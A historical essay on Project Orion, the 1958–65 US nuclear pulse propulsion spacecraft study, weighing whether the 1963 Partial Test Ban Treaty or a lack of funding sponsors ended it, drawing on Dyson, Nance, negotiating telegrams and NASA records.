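# Project Orion and the 1963 test-ban treaty as a case of technological restraint

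## What Project Orion was and how the spacecraft was to work

Project Orion was a United States study of a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. It ran from 1958 to 1965 at General Atomic, a San Diego division of General Dynamics, under Theodore Taylor, who had earlier designed atomic bombs. In the method, called nuclear pulse propulsion, the spacecraft ejects a nuclear charge behind it and the blast pushes it forward. It repeats this about once a second until it is going fast enough. Taylor's group spent about $10 million working out the theory, testing components and designing ships to carry people to Mars and beyond, but it never built one of the ships.

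Orion's place in arguments about stopping technologies goes back to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who spent fifteen months on the project. His *Death of a Project* (1965) presented its end as the first time in modern history that politics had suppressed a major expansion of human technology. The end is usually blamed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear explosions everywhere except underground. If the treaty did end Orion, the project is a case of what Matthijs Maas, who writes on AI governance, calls technological restraint. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) gives his definition of the term as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. Orion fits that definition only if the spacecraft could have worked.

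### From Ulam's missile to Taylor's ship

According to *Reflections on Project Orion* (Bernstein, 2020), Stanisław Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, began thinking about bomb propulsion in 1946. In 1955 he and Cornelius Everett wrote up the first detailed calculations. Their proposed vehicle weighed 12 tons, and each blast would have accelerated it at about 10,000 times the Earth's surface gravity, so it could not have carried people.

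In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, Taylor proposed crewed ships of 1,000 to 10,000 tons, with shock absorbers between the crew and the plate that took the blast. Bernstein, who worked on Orion as a young physicist, credits Taylor with designing both the largest and the smallest pure fission bombs ever tested. Dyson came from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to do much of the theory. In *Experiments with Bomb-Propelled Spaceship Models*, Dyson (1972) recalls that the project had three employees when he arrived and fifty when he left in September 1959.

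### One pulse

The ship carries a large stock of small nuclear charges. A jet of hot vapour ejects them one at a time from the back, and each explodes at a set distance behind the ship. Much of each charge's mass is inert material, which the explosion turns into a dense, fast cloud of plasma. Part of that cloud strikes the pusher plate, a heavy metal disc at the rear of the ship, and knocks it forward. The impact lasts well under a thousandth of a second. Shock absorbers between the plate and the ship compress, spreading out the jolt so that the crew feel a push of a few g, and then extend again. About a second after the blast, the plate is back in its neutral position, ready for the next blast. Water or ammonia cools the shock absorbers, and the resulting vapour ejects the next charge.

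The plasma piled up against the plate reaches about 120,000 kelvin, far hotter than the surface of the Sun. The plate doesn't melt, because the plasma stays that hot for only a few hundred millionths of a second, and heat needs longer than that to soak into metal. Each pulse strips off a very thin surface layer (ablation), while the rest of the engine stays below about 600°F (315°C). *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion* (Nance, 1964), a paper by the engineer who succeeded Taylor as director, compares this to flicking a hot coal off a rug and back into the fireplace, which doesn't burn the finger if done quickly. Over a whole mission, the plate might spend less than one second in contact with the plasma.

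### Why anyone would want to use bombs

A rocket moves by throwing material backwards, and the higher its exhaust velocity, the less propellant a mission needs. Dyson argued that nuclear explosions were worth tolerating because every other propulsion system then under development ran into one of two limits.

The first limit is temperature. A chemical rocket burns fuel to make hot gas, while an ordinary nuclear rocket heats gas by passing it through a reactor. Hotter gas leaves faster, but chemical reactions can only reach certain temperatures, and a reactor must not get hot enough to melt. Dyson put the maximum exhaust speed at about 4 kilometres per second for chemical rockets and 8 for nuclear ones. The second limit is power. A nuclear-electric system uses electricity from a reactor to accelerate a thin jet of charged particles. The jet can be very fast, but the generator's limited power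 keeps the thrust weak, so the ship gathers speed slowly.

Orion escapes the first limit because the hot debris touches the ship only briefly. It escapes the second because its energy comes from bombs exploded outside the ship, which need no coolant or radiators. Dyson claimed that this gave Orion high exhaust velocity and high thrust at the same time.

How much exhaust velocity matters follows from the rocket equation:

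starting mass ÷ final mass = e^(velocity change ÷ exhaust velocity)

Each time the required velocity change grows by an amount equal to the exhaust velocity, the starting mass is multiplied by e, about 2.7 (Dyson rounds this to 3). A total velocity change of 20 kilometres per second is five times a chemical rocket's exhaust velocity, so the rocket's starting mass must be e to the fifth power, or about 148, times its final mass. To bring ten tons to the end of the trip, it must start with nearly 1,500 tons. *Orion Space Propulsion* (Nance, Burke and Woodcock, 1965) gives a cautious and an optimistic exhaust velocity for the 1964 Orion design.

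| Propulsion | Exhaust velocity | Starting mass ÷ final mass, for 20 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical rocket | 4 km/s | 148 |
| Nuclear rocket | 8 km/s | 12 |
| Orion, cautious estimate | 18.15 km/s | 3.0 |
| Orion, optimistic estimate | 32.4 km/s | 1.9 |

These ratios make Orion look somewhat better than it was. "Final mass" means everything that arrives, including the engine, and Orion's engine weighed 91 tons, more than the payload of a basic Mars mission. G. Woodcock, of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, compared complete vehicles instead. For an eight-person, 450-day trip to Mars in a year when the planets lined up well, he estimated that Orion would need 367 tons in Earth orbit and a nuclear rocket that dropped its empty stages would need 833. He called that difference "not decisive", given that the nuclear rocket was well along in development and Orion was still a concept.

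He also thought the comparison slightly unfair, since planners had shaped that mission around the nuclear rocket. In a bad year, Orion needed 472 tons and the nuclear rocket 2,600. For an ambitious expedition, with twenty people and crossings of 100 days each way, Orion needed about 3,750 tons at the optimistic exhaust velocity. A nuclear rocket would have needed some 20 million tons for the crew ship alone, though slower crossings and a simpler return would have reduced the total to about 8,000. Orion's advantage was therefore modest for a first trip to Mars but much larger for more ambitious expeditions, which nobody had yet decided to make.

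### The big ship and the small one

The Orion of 1958 was to take off from the ground. Make's *Project Orion* (2007) describes a single-stage ship of 4,000 tons, able to put 1,600 tons into a 300-mile orbit, land 1,200 tons softly on the Moon, or take 800 tons to an orbit around Mars and back to Earth orbit. Some of the explosions on the way up would have yielded up to 5 kilotons. Taylor planned to go on the first trip to Mars. There was also a sketch of a 10,000-ton version, 185 feet across and 280 feet high.

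Some of the ship's size was unavoidable. An efficient nuclear bomb weighs at least a few hundred pounds, as Dyson explained in a 2012 foreword that Bernstein prints, and a ship meant to cross the solar system at speed needs about a thousand of them. With the structure to handle the bombs and absorb their blasts, the ship weighs thousands of tons. Exhaust velocity also falls as the engine shrinks, and a ship leaving the ground needs thrust greater than its weight.

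That last requirement does not apply to a ship that starts in orbit. In 1963 the group began studying such a ship for NASA and settled on an engine 10 metres across, light enough for a Saturn V, the chemical rocket used for the Moon landings, to lift in one piece. The first full set of calculations, for a 4,000-ton ship, had given an exhaust velocity of about 39 kilometres per second, while Nance's 1964 figures for the 10-metre engine work out at 18 to 25. The designers had given up roughly half the exhaust velocity so that NASA could launch the ship with rockets it was already building.

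Dyson describes the result as a ship that would carry eight people and 100 tons of payload quickly to Mars and back, and says the Saturn boosters accounted for more than half the estimated cost of the enterprise. In the design that Shipps (1965) describes in *Manned Planetary Exploration Capability Using Nuclear Pulse Propulsion*, a round trip of 400 to 450 days needed slightly more than four Saturn V loads, and one of 200 to 250 days needed between six and seven. During the firing periods, which lasted from a few minutes to about twenty, the crew would sit in a shielded compartment that was also a shelter from solar flares. Between firings the ship would tumble slowly end over end to give them some artificial gravity. On the longer trip, each extra pound of payload added only about two and a half pounds to the departure weight, so planners could leave the size of the crew open until a few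 years before launch.

### The flights at Point Loma

Only models of Orion ever flew. The group launched them in 1959 from a hillside at Point Loma in San Diego. Each weighed about 300 pounds and had an aluminium pusher plate, shock absorbers and a mechanism for ejecting and firing charges of conventional high explosive. Dyson remembers two-pound charges, while the San Diego Reader's *The Amazing San Diego Atomic Put-Put Rocket* describes three-pound charges packed in coffee cans. Several models blew apart, and Dyson kept a bag of the splinters in his desk.

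The last flight, in November 1959, succeeded. Brian Dunne, who ran the tests, wrote to Dyson that six charges had gone off with precision and that the parachute had opened exactly at the top of the climb. Sources disagree on the height. In the part of the letter printed in American Heritage (1980), Taylor, watching from the mountainside, estimates 100 metres by eye. San Diego Reader gives 100 feet. Nance and colleagues, in a technical paper, give around 200 feet (60 metres) on five charges of TNT, which is probably the most reliable figure.

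The flights showed that a vehicle could take a series of explosions from behind without tipping over, and that the plate, the shock absorbers and the ejector could work together. They provided no evidence about heat. As Dyson points out, the test vehicles were not true scale models, because no chemical explosive comes close to the power-to-mass ratio of a nuclear one.

### Would it have worked?

Dyson wrote in 1965 that nobody had seriously challenged the project's technical findings. That may well be true, but it is weaker evidence for the findings than it seems, because few people outside the project were in a position to challenge them. Orion was secret for nearly all of its existence. Nance got the basic facts declassified only in October 1964, nine months before Dyson's article appeared, and Dyson complains in the same article that scientists took no interest in propulsion.

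The group's own papers are better evidence, and they are fairly candid. The ship's survival depended on how much of the pusher plate each explosion would boil away. Dyson puts the limit at a few milligrams per square centimetre. Calculations showed a tolerable loss, and experiments that used high explosives to fire jets of plasma at metal samples agreed with the theory. The jets came reasonably close to the right pressure, temperature and duration, but they did not reach the right speed. Nance wrote in October 1964 that this ablation needed more experimental confirmation before it could be considered "adequately resolved", and he allowed that nature might "conspire against us".

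Other parts of the project were less uncertain. A computer program for predicting how the charges would expand closely matched measurements from Starfish, a high-altitude nuclear test in 1962. In smaller-scale tests in 1964, steel plate samples and shock absorbers survived repeated blows at the pressures and stresses of the full-sized engine. The machinery for ejecting one or two bombs a second was harder to design than the shock absorbers, but the group had several workable schemes.

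When funding ended, nearly all the work of turning the design into an engine remained. Day and Nance (1965), in *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion (Orion) Technical Status Summary and Ground-Oriented Development Plan*, set out ten milestones, none of which had been reached. The first was to expose a plate to a nuclear-driven blast, and the second was to fire one of the charges. Full-sized plates and shock absorbers came next, then a complete engine tested with conventional explosives, then flights in space. Kantrowitz (2002), in *Project Orion*, is sympathetic to the project and angry that it was "never allowed to progress to any meaningful test". Cegłowski (2026), in *More Bounce to the Ounce!*, is sure that it "would have worked great", but he also lists hazards, including duds, which leave the plate rebounding with no blast to meet it, and misfires that pelt it with shrapnel. He adds that in 1959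 only a nuclear test could have settled how turbulence in the plasma would affect the plate.

It would be unfair to assume that Orion was never viable, as Maas warns people tend to do when they look back at unbuilt technologies. Woodcock, who worked for NASA and had no stake in General Atomic, thought Orion's performance easier to predict than that of almost any rival in its class, and he raised no objection in principle. But Dyson's "rather firm technical basis" overstates the case. By 1965 the group had a good theory and encouraging partial tests, but the engine might still have failed or performed much worse than calculated. The first experiment that could have shown it wouldn't work was a small nuclear explosion underground, the only place the Partial Test Ban Treaty still allowed one.

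## The case that the test-ban treaty stopped Orion

The simplest and best argument that the Partial Test Ban Treaty ended Orion is that it made flying the spaceship illegal. An underground explosion could still have shown whether the pusher plate would survive, but it could not have led to a working spaceship. The popular version of this argument was in print by 1976, when the San Diego Reader wrote that the test ban "snuffed the nuclear fires of Orion".

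### What the treaty forbids

The treaty's title mentions only weapon tests, but its first article also bans "any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to the text in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty*. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, a State Department history, reports that George Ball, then acting Secretary of State, told President Kennedy that this phrase includes explosions for peaceful purposes. The ban therefore covered Orion's charges, even though they were meant to propel a ship. The United States also could not have helped another country fly one, because the article's second paragraph, in the Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963), prohibits "in any way participating in" such explosions anywhere.

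Much work on Orion remained legal. The treaty doesn't restrict design studies or chemical explosives, and it allows underground nuclear explosions if no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's border. General Atomic kept working on Orion for more than a year after the treaty came into force. In October 1964 Nance admitted that readers might wonder why anyone was still interested in such an engine "in these days of the nuclear test-ban treaties". He thought that experiments his group had already designed could answer the open questions about ablation in a very few years.

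Someone who blames the treaty can accept all of this and still point out that the development plan ended with flights in space, every one of which would have broken the treaty. A government can test a new warhead underground, and the warhead can serve its purpose in a silo without being fired, but an Orion ship is useful only while bombs explode behind it. Starting in orbit, as in NASA's version, would not have avoided the ban, which also covers space. Unless the treaty changed, anyone who funded the early stages would have been paying for an engine that nobody could legally test in flight or use.

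### Why it covers peaceful explosions

The campaign for a test ban began with fallout. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded about 15 megatons, though its designers had expected about 8. The fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and to the people of a nearby atoll. As it became clear that debris from tests reached every part of the world, people began to worry about its gradual build-up and about genetic damage. Governments negotiated on and off for eight years. They also wanted to slow the arms race, and the treaty's preamble lists ending all tests and ending radioactive contamination as goals.

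The Soviet and Western governments couldn't agree on a complete ban because they disagreed about inspection. Small underground tests are hard to tell from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted inspectors on Soviet territory. On 15 July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that he would allow none. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Harriman and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, then said they would accept a ban in three environments without inspection.

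Explosions in those environments are much harder to hide. Harold Brown, the Defense Department's head of research, told the Senate that a cheater could not be reasonably sure of concealing a test above one kiloton in the atmosphere or at high altitude. He said a 10-kiloton explosion was detectable out to 100 million kilometres, about two-thirds of the distance to the Sun. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the first satellites built to watch for tests were about to be launched.

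But detecting an explosion doesn't reveal its purpose. Ball said the treaty covered peaceful explosions because, without additional controls, they were too hard to distinguish from weapon tests. This would have been especially hard with Orion, since a ship setting off hundreds of nuclear charges could easily have hidden a weapon test among them. Ruling that out might have required letting Soviet inspectors examine American bombs. An exception for Orion would have brought back the inspection problem that the negotiators had just avoided.

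### The exemption the Americans gave up

Article II of the American and British draft made an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions if the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all agreed. According to Harriman's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected that such a clause would make the treaty less valuable in the eyes of the public. Harriman replied that Americans had considerable hopes for peaceful explosions and that leaving them out would make it harder to win the two-thirds vote he needed in the Senate, but Gromyko maintained his objection.

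He was also resisting a clause that would let countries withdraw, which mattered more to Washington. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, on the same day's talks, Harriman reports that Gromyko seemed ready to accept withdrawal if the Americans gave up peaceful uses. Two days later Harriman offered that trade, "though with reluctance" (*Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*).

The wording that outlawed Orion came from the Western side. The Soviet draft might have left the project legal because, as Hailsham pointed out, it banned only weapon tests and so permitted peaceful explosions. Harriman wanted the article to cover all nuclear explosions, and his instructions were to make sure the Soviets understood this if Article II was dropped.

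There is no good evidence that anyone asked the negotiators for an exemption for Orion itself. Orion Drive, an anonymous website about the project, says that Orion's advocates, including the Air Force, hoped for an exception for peaceful explosions or space travel, and they may well have. Harriman talked about peaceful uses in general, and Hailsham about "big experiments or engineering projects". On the eve of the initialling, Kennedy and his advisers discussed the words "any other nuclear explosion" at length. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records their worry that opponents would read the phrase as a ban on using nuclear weapons in war, but no discussion of propulsion.

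I doubt the lost clause would have saved Orion in any case.

It would have given Moscow a veto over a ship full of nuclear bombs while the US Air Force was paying for the design.

### How much fallout Orion would have caused

Dyson's fallout estimates were for the original ship, launched from the ground. In Web of Stories' *The nuclear test ban and the end of Project Orion*, an interview recorded in 1998, Dyson recalls looking up how many people each kiloton of fallout would kill. The group concluded that Orion would be a hazard to public health, but a very small one compared with coal mining or traffic accidents. Elsewhere in the interview, he estimates that each explosion would have been a few kilotons, and the total perhaps a few hundred.

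Accounts differ on what this meant in deaths. The usual version of Dyson's estimate is between 0.1 and 1 fatal cancers per launch. Bernstein remembers it as at least one per flight, and Orion Drive's *Fallout from Project Orion* gives ten. Estimates of this kind normally rest on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is completely safe:

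expected deaths = people exposed × average dose × risk per unit of dose

When billions of people each receive a tiny dose of radiation, the model predicts some deaths, even though the risk to any one person is negligible. Nobody could identify the victims, and some critics think the model exaggerates the harm from very low doses.

If we accept the model, though, the usual figure looks too low for ordinary fission bombs. Atmospheric tests released about 189 megatons of fission energy, and the average dose from them peaked at 0.11 millisieverts in 1963. For three billion people, at a typical modern risk of 5% per sievert, that year's dose would cause about 16,500 deaths, or 87 per megaton. A launch releasing 300 kilotons, all from fission, would then cause about 26 deaths. This crude estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out the doses from every other year.

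The group's expectation of cleaner bombs might explain part of the gap. Dyson told Hague (2002), in *'We'll make Saturn by '70'*, that they had assumed such bombs would come along and make the fallout acceptable. "But that never happened," he said. Starting above the atmosphere would have helped, but when Bernstein suggested it, Dyson replied that the Earth's magnetic field could capture the charged debris and guide it back down.

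Dyson had also compared Orion's fallout with that from weapon tests and nuclear war. Weapon tests were putting more fallout into the atmosphere each year than the whole Orion programme would, and a nuclear war would have been vastly worse. Once the treaty ended the superpowers' open-air tests, the first comparison no longer applied, and Orion's fallout would have stood out. By 1998 Dyson was calling a ground launch "completely unacceptable" by present-day standards.

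### Dyson changes sides

Dyson told the documentary outlet Retro Report that he had been "heart and soul for bombs". In the late 1950s he supported a common argument against a ban, that the Soviet Union could test in secret. He then spent the summers of 1962 and 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he had to decide which side he was on.

A graph of the number of tests per year since 1945 convinced Dyson that testing had to stop somewhere and that only a ban would stop it. As he remembers it, the number doubled about every three years. He thought this was because a test takes about three years to prepare and its results raise two new questions, each of which needs another test. At that rate, the number would have grown about a thousandfold in another thirty years. The real curve can't have been so smooth, since neither superpower tested in 1959 or 1960, but the Soviet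 Union resumed testing on an enormous scale in 1961.

Bernstein says the cancer estimate soured Dyson on Orion, and Dyson agrees that fallout had largely convinced him the project wasn't going to work. But he supported the treaty because of the graph.

The Wire Science's *Freeman Dyson and the Challenges of the First Nuclear Age* dates Dyson's Senate testimony to August 1963. He appeared for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) with Donald Brennan. According to FAS, the two discussed missile defence and the treaty's value in encouraging further agreements with the Soviet Union. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Dyson later said the treaty "meant death to Orion" and that he was very happy to have switched sides.

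Dyson's testimony is valuable because he loved the project and understood what he was giving up. But he had left General Atomic four years earlier and had no control over Orion's money. His account is good evidence that a well-informed supporter considered the treaty fatal to Orion, but much weaker evidence about why officials stopped paying for it.

### A bar that has lasted

The treaty has no end date and is difficult to amend. When the State Department let Harriman trade away peaceful uses, it thought an amendment might restore them later. An amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, now 64 of 126, including all three original parties (Washington, London and Moscow). The best-known attempt, at a conference in 1991, sought to extend the ban to underground tests rather than loosen it, and the United States made clear that it would block any amendment.

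Withdrawal is legally easier. A country can leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. Harriman had given up the peaceful-uses clause in exchange for this one, which also offered Orion a legal route, but a much harder one. The United States would have had to present a trip to Mars as a matter of supreme national interest, and the Soviet Union might well have resumed testing in the atmosphere.

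The treaty never bound France or China, which refused to sign it. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Both now abide by its provisions, according to the State Department history, but the treaty does not prohibit either from building an Orion.

Later agreements have mostly weakened Orion's legal position. Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, examined in The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition*, prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, though whether a propulsion charge counts as a weapon is debatable. There is a legal argument that the 1967 treaty overrides the test ban and permits nuclear explosions for propulsion, but it would have to overcome Ball's explanation that the ban covers peaceful explosions. *Legal Implications of Nuclear Propulsion for Space Objects* takes the more straightforward view that the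 1963 treaty bans Orion "in principle".

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would also ban underground tests, making even Orion's first nuclear experiment illegal. FAS's *Article I* explains that the drafters did not list specific environments because they wanted to avoid confusion about loopholes. But the treaty has not entered into force. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

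In his 2012 foreword, Dyson wrote that the political and environmental objections to Orion were "likely to be permanent". He also argued that small robotic spacecraft can now survey a planet with about a ton of equipment, so nobody would know what to do with a ship that carried a thousand tons. Even without the treaty, there might be little demand for Orion today.

Dyson claimed in 1965 that politics had never before in modern history suppressed a major expansion of technology, but he offered no survey of earlier cases to support this. He held four groups responsible for the suppression, only one of which was the treaty's promoters, and he thought most of those promoters had never heard of Orion. "Many will feel that the precedent is a good one," he wrote, and he allowed that it was perhaps wise to delay radical advances until humanity was better organised to cope with them. The people who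 had worked on Orion could not share that view. They still hoped to see their work produce results in their own lifetimes.

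## The case that Orion died for want of a sponsor

Officials began refusing to pay for Orion more than three years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed. This supports a rival account, in which the project ended because no agency with enough money had a use for it. Much of the evidence comes from Dyson's 1965 article, although people usually quote it for the claim that politics suppressed Orion.

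### From ARPA to the Air Force

When Taylor sought money in the spring of 1958, NASA did not yet exist. The only agency likely to pay bomb designers to work on a spaceship was the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new branch of the Defense Department. *Nuclear Pulse Propulsion – Orion and Beyond*, a 2000 paper by Schmidt, Bonometti and Morton of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, lists ARPA's awards: $1 million in July 1958 for ten months' work, $400,000 at the end of that year and another $1 million in August 1959. ARPA did not yet insist on a military justification, and General Atomic could name peaceful exploration of the planets as the main goal in the first contract.

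NASA opened that autumn and took over ARPA's civilian space projects, while the Air Force claimed the military ones. Neither wanted Orion, which was left as ARPA's only space project. According to Orion Drive's *History of Project Orion*, NASA turned Orion down on 10 February 1960, and a month later ARPA passed it to the Air Force. In a refusal from about this time, quoted by Kantrowitz, NASA explained that it would be "extremely difficult to divert funds from nearer-term projects". NASA refused again in September 1961, four months after Kennedy had committed the agency to landing on the Moon.

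Harold Finger, who ran NASA's work on nuclear rockets, later took responsibility for NASA's refusal to take over Orion. Donald Ostrander, who had overseen Orion at ARPA before moving to NASA, suggested the takeover and sent Finger to San Diego to review the project. *Ostrander vs. Finger, the frontier is delayed* (2005) reprints part of a 2002 interview in which Finger recalls telling the group that he saw no way to test the ship and nowhere to launch it. He argued that nobody would risk flying such a system without extensive ground tests, and he knew of no place to do them. "Fundamentally, I killed the program," he says, and he dates this to 1961 or 1962.

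Finger had a competing project to protect, and he was speaking forty years later and could not find his original report. But he applied a similar standard to his own programme. In the full interview, *Oral History Transcript* (2002), he says Los Alamos wanted to launch nuclear rockets from the ground. He ruled it out because a launch might fail and he knew of no site that anyone would be willing to sacrifice.

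### The need for a military purpose

Air Force rules allowed it to pay only for projects that had a direct military requirement, and there was none for visiting Mars. Taylor's group carried on with much the same technical work, but the officers in charge of the contract, some of whom sympathised with the group's real aim, had to defend the project each year as a weapon.

The Space Review's *Starfleet was closer than you think*, which draws on declassified Air Force papers, describes how two young captains, Donald Mixson and Frederick Gorschboth, planned to use Orion as a weapon. They proposed putting dozens of Orions in three tiers of orbits. The ships would keep missiles out of reach of a surprise attack and carry interceptors to shoot down Soviet missiles. In January 1961 General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, signed a formal requirement for a "Strategic Earth Orbital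 Base". The base had to be able to attack targets including "bodies of the solar system occupied by an enemy". General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, then proposed spending $1.36 billion on the base and Orion propulsion over five years, which was 18 percent of his planned space development budget.

Orion now had its military requirement, but the civilians in charge of the Pentagon didn't find it convincing. Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, approved LeMay's programme but declined to ask for the money, because he expected Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, to refuse. Power appealed to Harold Brown. On 15 November 1962 Brown replied that development would be high-risk. Even if the military came to need large manoeuvrable payloads in space, he wrote, it was "far from clear that substantial investment in ORION is warranted now".

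The Space Review blames this on a lack of vision, but Brown's doubts seem reasonable because the United States was already putting missiles in silos and submarines, where they were hard to destroy. John Burke, the Air Force officer who presented the military case in the 1965 paper by Nance and colleagues, proposed some twenty armed Orions in deep space, where an attack would take a day or more to reach them. He still expected the country to rely mainly on missiles based on land and at sea.

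To keep its Air Force contract, Orion had to look like a weapon, and McNamara and Brown could see that its military uses were, in Dyson's words, "either spurious or positively undesirable". The contract also made it harder to find a better sponsor. NASA was the obvious choice for a ship meant to explore the planets, but Congress had told it to stay out of military work, and it didn't want the trouble of a secret project.

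The refusals kept Orion small. ARPA awarded it $2.4 million, so if the total was $10 million, the other funders together put in roughly $1.5 million a year from 1960. Bille (2022) gives a total of about $11 million. An early estimate for developing a working ship was $100 million a year for twelve years. A few sympathetic officers could keep a study going, but they could not raise that much.

### NASA's interest and its final refusal

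NASA awarded its first Orion contract, a small one, in July 1963. Interest came from the Marshall center and the Office of Manned Space Flight, where people were beginning to worry about what they would do after the Moon landings. Finger still saw "no reason to waste our time studying that one". Negotiators in Moscow initialled the test-ban treaty on 25 July, and their governments signed it on 5 August.

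The NASA study went ahead anyway and produced the design for the smaller ship that would start from orbit. Enthusiasm for the project outlasted the signing of the treaty, at least at Marshall, whose director, Wernher von Braun, wrote a report recommending Orion in 1964.

The Air Force had grown tired of paying for a project that McNamara would not let expand. In 1964 it announced that it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution. NASA declined in December. According to Bille, NASA told the Air Force that it was staying with chemical rockets, though it was still developing a nuclear one. In January 1965 Burke wrote that the Defense Department considered Orion technically sound, but "without NASA support the DOD and Air Force will not continue the program". General Atomic stopped research in February, and the Air Force formally closed the project on 30 June.

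### The four groups Dyson blamed

Dyson blamed the Defense Department, NASA's leaders, the treaty's promoters and the scientific community for Orion's death. He thought each had acted on principles that were wise in general but had little to do with Orion's merits.

The Defense Department's leaders had spent years stopping the Air Force from building technically interesting things it didn't need. Their worst experience was the nuclear-powered aeroplane, which cost about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. That was a hundred times what Orion cost. McNamara had since stopped the B-70 bomber and the Dynasoar orbital plane before they became as expensive. Dyson says that Orion looked like another such extravagance, and that given the case the Air Force presented, the department was "unquestionably right" to refuse.

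NASA's leaders at first kept away from Orion because it was a secret military project. By 1964 the secrecy mattered less, since the Air Force had officially asked for NASA's support. They now mainly wanted to keep the space programme popular, which meant avoiding spectacular public failures. Dyson thought that any responsible official would picture a shipload of atomic bombs going off together and "wiping out half of Florida". He considered such an accident easy to prevent but didn't think anyone could remove the fear of it.

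The treaty's promoters included the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the White House staff, much of Congress and the President's Science Advisory Committee. If Dyson is right, most of them had never heard of Orion and so made the spaceship illegal without considering whether anyone should build it. The exceptions included some influential members of the science committee, who had successfully opposed putting offensive nuclear weapons in orbit. They opposed Orion because they knew it as an Air Force plan for large-scale military operations in space, which was also why it still had funding.

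Scientists contributed to Orion's end by doing nothing. Most of them regarded propulsion as a job for engineers and cared more about instruments than about the rockets that carried them. Dyson imagined a scientist who has just failed to get half a million dollars from NASA for a telescope and then hears that a new engine costing a few billion might let him study Jupiter and Saturn up close in fifteen years. Dyson found it understandable that this scientist would not be enthusiastic.

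All this counts against Dyson's claim that politics suppressed Orion. Three of his four groups did little more than decline to fund it or take an interest in it, which is how most proposals for expensive machines end. He was also inferring what NASA's leaders thought in 1964, five years after he had left the project.

### Would Orion have continued without the treaty?

| Date | Decision | Time from the treaty's signing |
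|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | NASA refuses Orion | 3½ years before |
| March 1960 | ARPA hands it to the Air Force | nearly 3½ years before |
| September 1961 | NASA refuses again | almost 2 years before |
| November 1962 | Brown refuses to expand it | 9 months before |
| July 1963 | NASA awards its first contract | 1 month before |
| December 1964 | NASA declines to share the cost | 16 months after |
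| January 1965 | NASA's decision becomes public | 17 months after |

Given these dates, Orion was unlikely to have grown into a real development programme even without the treaty. McNamara and Brown were already refusing to expand it, and the Air Force gave up because they kept refusing. The treaty was decisive only if NASA would otherwise have agreed to sponsor Orion in December 1964.

That is possible. The Orion that NASA turned down in 1960 and 1961 was an enormous ship that would take off from the ground. The 1964 version would ride to orbit on NASA's rockets and start from there, and it would have von Braun's support. General Atomic's plan for ground tests with chemical explosives also answered Finger's complaint about testing.

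But the plan still ended with flights that the treaty had banned, which may be why NASA decided against a programme costing $100 million a year. The 17 months of work after the signing don't disprove this, because finishing a cheap study did not commit anyone to building a ship. NASA did not have to face the problem until the Air Force asked it for substantial funding.

The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the known accounts of NASA's final decision are mostly second-hand. Dyson attributes the decision to fear of a political disaster but quotes no NASA document. Burke reported the result without NASA's reasons. Finger doesn't mention the treaty when he explains why he opposed Orion. A memo from NASA's leaders in December 1964 citing the treaty would greatly strengthen the case. One place to look for it is the expanded edition of George Dyson's history of the project, which Recomendo's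 *Nuclear bomb rockets* says he published in 2025 with new documents and full citations.

The best evidence from inside NASA is Woodcock's part of the paper by Nance and colleagues, dated March 1965. He listed six operational problems, including fallout, artificial radiation belts and the danger of launching large amounts of plutonium from Cape Kennedy, but the treaty wasn't among them. Woodcock expected one mission to put no more fission products into the atmosphere than a few kilotons of weapon tests would, but he said NASA had to regard even this as undesirable.

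One way to avoid the fallout was to set off no bombs until the ship was 100,000 kilometres from Earth. In the case Woodcock describes, an ordinary nuclear rocket would carry Orion that far, so NASA would have needed to build Orion's supposed rival first. This plan would also have added about 60 percent to the mass in Earth orbit. If the same increase applied to the basic Mars trip, Orion's 367 tons would become nearly 590, against 833 for the nuclear rocket alone. Woodcock was an engineer and did not speak for NASA's leaders, but the problems he describes would have existed even without a treaty.

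### What happened to the nuclear rocket

The nuclear rocket programme, best known by the name of its engine, NERVA, gives some idea of what might have happened if NASA had agreed to sponsor Orion. No treaty forbade NERVA, because its reactor worked without a nuclear explosion.

The reactor-powered rocket program also had the sponsors that Orion lacked. NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission ran it through a joint office under Finger, who testified about it to two congressional committees in February 1964 alone (U.S. Congress, 1964). When a reactor test in November 1962 damaged the core, engineers suspected that the flow of propellant had shaken the fuel elements. They spent the next year testing components and full-scale reactors, and confirmed the cause by reproducing the failure in a cold reactor. Orion never had a sponsor who would pay for a failure of that size and a year of investigation.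 For the 1968 fiscal year, Congress gave NASA $46.5 million for nuclear rockets, more than four times Orion's total cost.

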